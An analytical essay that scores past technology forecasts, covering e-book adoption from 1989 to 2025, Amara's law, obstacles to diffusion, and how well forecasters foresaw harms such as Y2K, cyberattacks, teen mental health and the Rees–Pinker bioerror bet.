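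These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it takes to reach most people there. The economists infer the arrival date from the shape of the curve showing how the technology's use later grew in that country. They take a curve further to the right as a sign of late arrival, and a lower curve as a sign of less intensive use.

Newer technologies do seem to arrive sooner after their invention, but inconsistent invention dates exaggerate the trend. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell, which gives a lag of 56 years, and electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives 37 years. But they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, which gives two years. The lag for 4G would be longer if they had counted from the first laboratory work on it.

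Countries have become more alike in when they get a technology but not in how much they use it, according to a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018). Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as rich ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person.

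Mobile networks look like an exception, but the figures behind this count everyone within range of a 4G signal, including people with no phone. Fink and colleagues use them to estimate that the intensity of 4G use in developing economies is 135% of the level in rich countries, and call this evidence that developing economies leapfrogged older technology. Coverage also came closer than use to meeting the Elon and Pew forecast of cheap mobile connections for everyone.

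### The electronic book from 1989 to 2025

The electronic book attracted confident forecasts for more than two decades, and the results are now fairly clear.

*Future Stuff* gave the electronic book reader odds of 100% for 1990. According to Richardson, the book described a small computer with a detachable touch-sensitive screen and no keyboard. The viewer would cost $15,000 and read $12 discs that each held 500 texts, or about two cents a text. Sony started selling a hand-held disc reader in Japan in 1990, and in America about a year later for around $550, though few Americans bought one. The forecast was nearly right about the date, but its prices were far too high for the machine and far too low for the texts. Richardson notes that publishers ended up charging as much for electronic copies as for paper ones.

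In 1995 the New York Times critic Christopher Lehmann-Haupt predicted, in a forecast that Elon University has preserved, that electronic books would be easier to handle than laptops. They were by 1999, but that April a Slashdot reader complained that the Rocket, one of the first dedicated e-readers, had only 421 titles available, some of them more expensive than the printed book.

Joseph Jacobson, the physicist featured in the New York Times Magazine's story on electronic paper, made the boldest claim. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, he predicted that "radio paper" would replace ordinary paper in about five years. Its sheets would receive text by radio and draw power from the light in the room. His company, E Ink, had so far sold shop signs whose letters had to be at least two inches tall. Investors, many of them book and newspaper publishers, had still put in more than $50 million.

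E Ink's screens reached book readers on time, in a device Sony launched in Japan in 2004, but they did not replace paper. Newspapers lost most of their print readers over the following two decades, but to ordinary screens rather than radio paper.

A sceptical forecast about e-books did better at first. In *eBooks*, a public radio commentary from November 2000, an engineer predicted that they would "flounder at best" because they would not appeal to the small group who buy most of the books. E-books did flounder for about seven years, but when they took off, heavy readers were among the keenest buyers.

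The change came with Amazon's Kindle in 2007. *The Future of Reading* reports that it launched with more than 88,000 titles, about 200 times as many as the Rocket had. Sales rose so quickly that forecasts of the end of print returned. In August 2010 Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, where Jacobson worked, said the physical book had five years left, and forum users were making similar forecasts for 2020. The idea had some basis, since Amazon was selling more Kindle books than printed ones by May 2011.

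E-books peaked at a little over a fifth of American publishers' consumer revenue in about 2014, then fell back. Print made up 76.3% of consumer revenue in 2025, according to the Association of American Publishers, quoted in Paper Clips' *Publishing Revenues Totaled $33.4 Billion for Calendar Year 2025*. That leaves less than a quarter for e-books, audiobooks and everything else. At religious presses, the association reports, e-books brought in $49.9 million of $926.4 million, or 5%. Revenue figures somewhat understate e-book use, because e-books are often cheaper than print and because publishers' figures miss most self-published titles.

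Surveys of readers show the same plateau. In October 2025, 64% of American adults had read a printed book in the past year, 31% had read an e-book and 26% had listened to an audiobook, according to Pew Research Center's *Book reading habits in the U.S. vary by education*. E-books had gained only one percentage point since 2021, according to EMARKETER's *Digital reading gains ground but trails print's reach*. Even that gain may not be real, since Pew switched in between from phone interviews to a mix of web and phone. Many people added e-books without giving up paper. The three formats add up to 121%, but only 75% of adults read any book, so the average reader used about 1.6 formats.

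The forecasts failed in different ways. Some had the wrong date, some the wrong share of buyers, and some the wrong use.

| Forecast | Date | Share | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future Stuff*, 1989: on sale in 1990 | About a year late in America | None given | Mostly dictionaries and encyclopedias, not novels |
| Jacobson, 2000: replaces paper in about five years | First reader on time | Far too high | Books and shop labels, not newspapers |
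| Andersen Consulting, 2000: 10% of consumer sales by 2005 | Six years late | Right in the end | Right |
| Negroponte, 2010: physical book dead by 2015 | – | Far too high | Right |

These errors call for different corrections. Adding six years to Andersen's date would have fixed the forecast, but no plausible delay would have fixed Jacobson's, because most readers still wanted paper a quarter of a century later. The World Economic Forum's survey contains both kinds of error. Internet access was on course to reach its threshold a few years late, but connected clothing sold so little that a later date would hardly have helped. Errors about what a product would be used for are harder to count, because a scorer can easily mark a product as a hit when it succeeded at something else, as *Future Stuff*'s birdwatching binoculars did.

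### Testing Amara's saying

Technologists often quote Roy Amara's claim that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Amara headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, while Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found it unclear when or in what context Amara said it. The idea goes back to at least 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called it a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

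Licklider counted ten years as the long run, but others count it as the short run. Matt Ridley's book *How Innovation Works*, quoted by Zender, puts the turning point at about fifteen years. On this view, expectations are too high for ten years ahead and too low for twenty. Without dates, nothing could refute the saying, because a defender can assign every disappointment to the short run and every surprise to the long run. Ridley's version would be wrong if twenty-year forecasts were usually too optimistic as well.

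A simple model shows when the saying should hold. Suppose a forecaster expects another 4% of the population to adopt a new product each year, while actual adoption follows an S-curve that is steepest in year 12.

| Years after launch | Straight-line forecast | S-curve that levels off at 100% | S-curve that levels off at one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | 10% |
| 15 | 60% | 77% | 26% |
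| 20 | 80% | 96% | 32% |

If everyone eventually adopts the product, the forecast is too high at first and too low from about year 12, much as Ridley says. If adoption levels off at a third of the population, as it has so far for e-books, the forecast is too high throughout. So Amara's saying is roughly true of technologies that nearly everyone ends up using, but nobody knows in advance which ones those will be.

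The first half of the saying has good support. Most of the failed ten-year forecasts expected too much too soon, including nearly all the ones about driverless cars. Most of the exceptions were about things that were already popular, such as smartphones, whose sales IDC underestimated, and the video calls and cloud storage on Lessin's list.

Kurzweil's hit rate, as judged by volunteers, fell from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty, and most of the failures were things that had not happened. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) had guessed the result by shifting the earlier scores towards "false", and expected 35–45% of the verdicts to be plainly false. About half were. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had also failed to arrive after 33 years.

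Kurzweil is an unusually optimistic forecaster, so his record alone can't settle the matter. Some forecasters have also underestimated progress, such as the AI researchers who expected machines to need four decades to prove publishable theorems. But people usually defend Amara's law with technologies they already know succeeded. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) uses the internet and digital music, whereas flying cars and limb regrowth have disappointed in the long run too.

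Lists of forecasts have the opposite bias. They can't show how badly people underestimated a technology that nobody thought to mention. *Future Stuff*, for example, left out the mobile phone. A proper test would be to choose a set of technologies at the start, ask people how widely each would be used after ten and twenty years, and include the ones that failed in the results.

### What slowed some technologies and not others

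Digitopoly attributes early overestimates to friction, meaning the budgets, training, contracts and routines that an engineer doesn't see in the laboratory. Some of these obstacles look more important than others in the cases.

Many technologies started late because they cost too much. MIT Technology Review's *Electronic Paper Turns the Page* describes how Xerox stopped work on electronic paper in 1977 because the circuits behind the page were stiff and costly, and the result looked like an expensive substitute for a laptop screen. But cost can't explain why e-books levelled off. The cheapest Kindle fell from $399 in 2007 to $79 in 2011, and within about three years the e-book's share of revenue had stopped growing.

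**Complementary systems** explain more. A reading device is of little use with 421 books, and converting each book for the Kindle cost publishers about $200. Music had a similar problem. Engineers had compressed songs into small files by the 1990s, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but no one could lawfully sell them on a large scale. Digitopoly partly credits the solution to a later format, AAC, whose patent owners pooled their rights and offered standard terms. Apple used AAC for its music store. Forecasters who considered only compression would have expected large-scale digital music sales years too early.

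Habit seems to keep people using an older technology mainly when the replacement offers little that they want. EMARKETER attributes the survival of print to tired eyes and the pleasure of holding a book, which is plausible, but people were also used to CDs, film cameras and paper maps, and gave them up. Streaming offered nearly all recorded music for a monthly fee, while a new e-book often cost about as much as the paperback and was harder to lend or resell.

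Users may want something different from what a technology's designer had in mind. VideaHealth built software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, and Digitopoly reports that its coloured overlays won dentists over. Dentists could already find cavities, but the colours helped them persuade reluctant patients to have fillings.

Regulation affects the spread of cars, drugs and implants, but it has little to do with the failures of home 3D printers, stress gum or 3D television.

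Having something to sell made forecasts worse. In January 2000 an IBM vice president predicted in The New York Times that computer networks would be all-pervasive within two to three years (Patrick, *Quote about the the new millenium in New York Times*). Forecasters can also oversell a theory. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, describes how Kurzweil added one point from before the silicon era to a chart of shrinking transistors, which made the fitted curve show ever faster progress. Metaculus users had nothing to sell, but their forecast for driverless trucks was also years too early.

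The fast cases also suggest that a technology spreads quickly when people already own what it runs on or will soon replace it, which forecasters could have checked in advance. If people replace their phones every three years, a feature built into every new phone can reach nearly everyone in about three years. But Americans buy enough new cars to replace the whole fleet only about every 18 years. Anyone with a web browser could try generative AI on the day it came out, without buying a new phone.

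However, many people who own a device that can display e-books don't read any. iPhone owners have been able to read Kindle books without buying a Kindle since 2009, and nine in ten American adults now have a smartphone, but fewer than a third of them read an e-book last year.

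## Which harms the forecasts saw and which they missed

Popular writers and experts also warned about harms. These warnings are effect claims, and they are hard to score because a bad outcome can have several causes. The table covers eleven harms that forecasters stressed or could have stressed before 2020. Many of its measures of how much attention forecasters gave these harms come from two surveys. In 2004 Elon and Pew asked 1,286 internet experts about the world of 2014, and in 2015 the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* listed possible harms beside its 21 tipping points.

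| Harm and date of warning | Attention at the time | Outcome about ten years on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium bug, 1990s | Very high | Scattered, mostly minor failures in 2000 | Strong on the outcome, weak on what repairs prevented |
| Self-replicating technologies, 2000 | High among technologists | No such disaster | Strong |
| Devastating attack on networks or the power grid, 2004 | 66% of experts expected one | None in the United States | Fairly strong, though "devastating" had no definition |
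| Surveillance and loss of privacy, 2004 and 2015 | 59% of experts; 8 of 21 lists | Widespread | Strong |
| Polarization and echo chambers, 2004 and 2015 | 32% of experts; 3 of 21 lists | American polarization rose | Strong on the rise, contested on the cause |
| Distraction and compulsive use, 2010 and 2015 | Widely debated; 3 of 21 lists | Heavy use of phones | Contested on the harm |
| Job losses, 2015 | 8 of 21 lists | American employment grew | Strong on the total |
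| Crime using cryptocurrency, 2015 | No list | Billions of dollars lost each year | Strong |
| Adolescent depression and anxiety, 2015 | No list | Worse than in 2010 in the United States | Contested on the cause |
| Biological attack or accident, 2002 | A public bet | Depends on how Covid-19 began | Contested |
| Pandemic, up to 2020 | Tenth by impact in January 2020 | Nearly two million confirmed deaths in 2020 | Strong |

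### The millennium bug

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would then give the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65. Forecasts of the damage ranged from wrong bills to the failure of banks and power stations. The consultancy Gartner estimated that the world would spend $300–600 billion on repairs.

Little went wrong with computers when the year changed to 2000. The United States lost some satellite intelligence for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

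The economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 article, *The Y2K Scare*, that countries and small firms that had made few Y2K repairs got through almost as smoothly as the rest. His comparison challenges what programmers often say, that the warnings look foolish only because people acted on them. If repairs had prevented nine in ten serious failures, a country that made none should have had ten times as many as an equally exposed country that made them.

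But the countries were probably not equally exposed. Italy and Russia, two common examples, depended less on old computer systems than the United States did, and any country that bought new American software got the repairs with it. Small firms could also fix things after they broke, which a bank with millions of accounts could not safely do.

The bug therefore only partly supports the idea that warnings turn out wrong because they prompt prevention. Engineers fixed real faults, but not all of them, as the Sheffield error shows. But the quiet New Year in less prepared countries suggests that the forecasts of collapse would have been wrong even without the repairs. The psychologist Steven Pinker has cited the bug as a doomsday prediction that proved false. That description fits the forecasts of collapse but not the warnings about particular systems.

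Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can make the same defence, so testing it requires a comparison group of people who ignored the warning. Most of the other harms in the table have no such group.

### Bill Joy's self-replicating technologies

In April 2000, three months after the Y2K bug caused no disaster, Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had met Kurzweil in 1998 and read an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted much of what Kurzweil predicted and found it alarming.

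Joy warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought small groups could misuse them because, unlike nuclear weapons, which take rare materials and a large facility to build, these technologies might need little more than knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, which a bomb can't do. If a machine's numbers doubled every hour, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 hours. Joy proposed that scientists give up some lines of research.

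Two researchers, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, replied that Joy had considered the technology but left out how society would respond to it. Protesters and regulators were already slowing genetically modified crops, for example, and could slow other technologies too. Eric Drexler, whose writing had made self-replicating nanomachines famous, argued in 2004 with Chris Phoenix that molecular factories would not need to replicate themselves.

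Joy's main date was 2030, so his essay is not a ten-year forecast and cannot yet be fully judged. Nothing like the machines he described existed by 2010. His worry about engineered organisms has held up better. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for layers of defence before anyone can use the same methods to make effective weapons.

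### A devastating attack by 2014

In the 2004 canvassing, two thirds of the experts agreed that at least one devastating attack would hit "the networked information infrastructure or the country's power grid" within ten years. According to Elon University, most people who had written about the subject in the early 1990s also expected malicious attacks. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer at Sun, compared a criminal with a computer network to one with an atomic bomb, since both could attack a million people at once. Those who played down the danger tended to oppose government controls on encryption. Politics may have shaped their view of the risk, as it may have for officials who wanted the controls.

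No attack on American networks or the American grid by 2014 was devastating in the ordinary sense. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation, but the power stayed on. The closest events came later and began in Ukraine. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people there for a few hours in December 2015, and in June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The usual window runs to 2017, so a lenient scorer could count NotPetya as a hit. On a plain reading the forecast was wrong, because most people's networks and power supplies kept working.

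The same experts also considered slower harms such as surveillance, and 59% agreed that networked devices would lead to more arrests by 2014, in democracies as well as under authoritarian governments. Nobody has a count of such arrests, but the forecast looks broadly right. American mobile phone companies reported receiving 1.3 million law enforcement demands for customer data in 2011.

The forecasters did worse on polarization. Only 32% agreed that most people would use the internet to filter out opposing political views, making consensus harder to reach. About half disagreed or disputed the question. American polarization did increase, but it is unclear how much the internet contributed. One study found that polarization had grown most among older people, who used the internet least. Experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months in 2020 had almost no effect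 on their political attitudes. In an earlier experiment, however, people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly less polarized in their opinions on policy.

Another item was the claim that larger online social networks would increase trust in society. Elon University found that writers in the early 1990s had mostly leaned toward the same view, yet the share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted did not rise. Justin Hall, an early blogger and one of the exceptions, expected in 1995 that advertisers would send people more personalised mail than their friends did. He wrote, "They will know us, and they will manipulate us." He was describing targeted advertising well before most people had used the web.

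### The lists in "Deep Shift"

By 2015 experts could easily name gradual harms. *Deep Shift* lists negative impacts for 19 of its 21 tipping points, 81 entries in all. Privacy or surveillance, job losses, and hacking or poor data security each appear in eight of these lists. Echo chambers or political fragmentation appear in three, and addiction or distraction in another three.

Many of these warnings were accurate. The list for "digital presence" includes identity theft, online bullying, inaccurate information and algorithms that people cannot inspect, all of which became common complaints. The evidence is clearest for the warnings about privacy. In 2017 hackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, and a year later Facebook admitted that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on up to 87 million of its users.

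Yet the lists don't show which harms mattered most. The World Economic Forum did not ask respondents how likely or how serious any harm would be. "Existential threat to humanity" is the last of eight entries in the list for an AI on a company board. It takes up one line, as does the warning that 3D-printed parts may be stronger in one direction than another. A "digital Pearl Harbor", in which hackers leave a country without food, fuel and power for weeks, appears under "Unknown, or cuts both ways", next to the more efficient use of cars and tools.

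A writer who lists 81 harms will seldom miss one, just as easy forecasts raise a hit rate, so the lists deserve more credit for breadth than for foresight.

Job loss is the only harm *Deep Shift* discusses at length. It cites an Oxford study that put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two, and weighs the new jobs the Industrial Revolution created against the misery it caused along the way. The study was about which jobs machines might be able to do, but readers could easily take it as a forecast of unemployment. American employers had about 15 million more people on their payrolls at the end of 2025 than ten years earlier. The study's range extends to 2033, though, and the effect on particular groups may differ from the total. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, a former vice-chair of the council behind *Deep Shift*, and two colleagues found that employment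 of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones.

The council's largest omission was the harm from cryptocurrency. It listed six benefits and no harms for a world with 10% of its GDP on blockchains. In 2024, Americans reported losing $9.3 billion to crimes involving cryptocurrency, according to the FBI, and gangs that lock up hospitals' computers usually demand payment in cryptocurrency.

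Cryptocurrency never came near the 10% threshold, so these harms did not depend on the predicted level of adoption. Similarly, almost no consumer products are made on 3D printers, but the council's warning that people would print guns has come true, because a printed gun needs only one printer and one buyer. A forecaster who is too optimistic about adoption may still be right about crime. Other harms do depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment among drivers, which would require millions of driverless cars.

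*Deep Shift* partly foresaw the harm from distraction. It warned that connected glasses would cause accidents. Few people bought the glasses, but phones were already distracting drivers. American police reports attributed about 3,500 road deaths to distraction in 2015 and 3,300 in 2023. The true numbers are probably higher, because drivers seldom admit they were reading a message.

### Teenagers and technology panics

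None of the 21 lists mentions depression or anxiety among teenagers, though technology's effect on both has since become one of the most disputed questions about it. Some of the insiders who answered the Elon and Pew surveys later said they had missed the internet's effect on emotion.

In a national survey, the share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, then fell to 53% in 2023. In the 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones, social media and the loss of unsupervised play. Other researchers doubt that the evidence supports such a large effect. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being in three large surveys. That figure is an average across all kinds of use and teenagers,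 so it could hide serious harm to a minority. It also can't show whether going online makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers go online more.

In her 2020 article *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben explains why the argument feels familiar. She begins with a doctor who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children in a study were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She then describes a cycle with four stages. Parents and commentators become alarmed about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians pass the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch, with no theory carried over from the last technology. Before they can reach a firm answer, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to it, as it moved from radio to television, then to video games, and then to social media.

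Haidt replies that earlier false alarms don't make this one false. He argues that measured illness among the young rose suddenly in several countries when smartphones spread, but not when radio and comic books did. Families also kept the radio in the living room, while young people take their phones to school and to bed.

The coincidence in time is evidence, but it is weak by itself because other things changed in the same years, including how doctors screened for depression. Orben's history is a poor guide to how likely a new warning is to be right, because people call a warning a panic only when they think it was mistaken, and so leave out the warnings about cigarettes and leaded petrol. Her account better explains why the answer comes so late. If research takes ten years and the technology changes every five, a firm conclusion about one product will always come after most users have moved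 to another.

### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. Under the terms quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and should exclude indirect deaths. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 going to charity.

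*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay the two men wrote together, sets out both sides of their argument about biological disasters. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. If 10,000 people had the wish and one in 10,000 of them had the ability, there would be one capable person, whose plot would probably fail. Rees thought one was too many if the damage could spread around the world. They agreed that such disasters are unlikely, but not astronomically so. Pinker's calculation covers only terrorism, and Rees could also point to accidents, such as the escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a British laboratory site in 2007.

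The even odds favoured Pinker because he accepted the bet with only four years left. If Rees had thought there was a 50% chance over the full 18 years, spread evenly, the chance in the last four would have been 1 − 0.5^(4/18), or about 14%. Rees believed the danger was growing, which would raise that figure, but the danger would have to grow very steeply for the figure to reach 50%.

Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. Rees had worded the prediction to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed that they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they put off the decision. That June, The Star's *The next global disaster is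 on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared that Rees had already won.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this test from Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved "No" after 588 people had made forecasts, so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

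Ridley, a friend of both men who thinks the virus leaked from the laboratory, asked them in late 2024 what they believed. Pinker put the chance of a leak at 60%, and Rees also thought a leak more likely than not. Pinker still expected to win the bet, even though both men thought Rees had probably been right. Ridley complains that the agencies were never going to commit themselves. Most of them had taken no position, and one, Public Health England, had closed. Like the bet, the Metaculus forecast of 1% was about what agencies would announce, so it is little guide to the chance of a leak.

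Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, defends the settlement by arguing that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, even though scientists should keep changing their minds with new evidence. He accepts that winning does not resolve the scientific question. The bet on blogs and The New York Times had been just as loosely worded.

The origin remains in dispute, so the prediction itself, as distinct from the bet, cannot be judged. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory leak more likely, with low confidence. That was too late for the bet, and the CIA is not a public health agency. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that scientists still considered spread from bats through another animal the most likely explanation. A World Health Organization advisory group reported that June, and the organisation called the work "unfinished". NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes American politicians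 and scientists still arguing about the origin in July 2026.

### Where pandemics ranked before 2020

Ordinary pandemics were easier to foresee. The World Economic Forum's yearly *Global Risks Report* ranks dangers over the next ten years by likelihood and impact. For most of its history, it has based these rankings on a survey of experts and leaders. Pandemics came fourth by impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008, when bird flu was in the news. They then dropped out of the top five until 2015, when infectious disease came second after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. By 2019 it had fallen to tenth, although that year's report had a chapter on biological risks. It was tenth again in the January 2020 report, which appeared after the first cases in Wuhan but relied on a survey from the previous autumn, and it rose to first in the 2021 report.

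From 2007 to 2020, pandemics never ranked among the top five risks by likelihood. A simple count suggests that they deserved more attention. Influenza pandemics that each killed at least a million people began in 1918, 1957 and 1968, or three times in about a century. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Someone who knew no virology could have made this estimate in 2010, and it would have been a better guide than the rankings, which gave no odds.

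A pandemic is sudden and frightening, so its low rank counts against the idea that vivid, sudden harms draw attention away from gradual ones. *Deep Shift* doesn't support the idea either, since it lists lost privacy as often as hacking. The best evidence for the idea is from 2004, when twice as many experts expected a devastating attack as expected polarization. However, nearly as many expected more surveillance as expected an attack.

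Events that were recent at the time of each forecast explain the pattern better. Bird flu and Ebola each pushed disease up the rankings for a short time. The experts who expected an attack on the grid answered three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and one year after a blackout that cut off about 50 million people in North America. By autumn 2019, ten years had passed since the last pandemic began, and it had been milder than many people feared.
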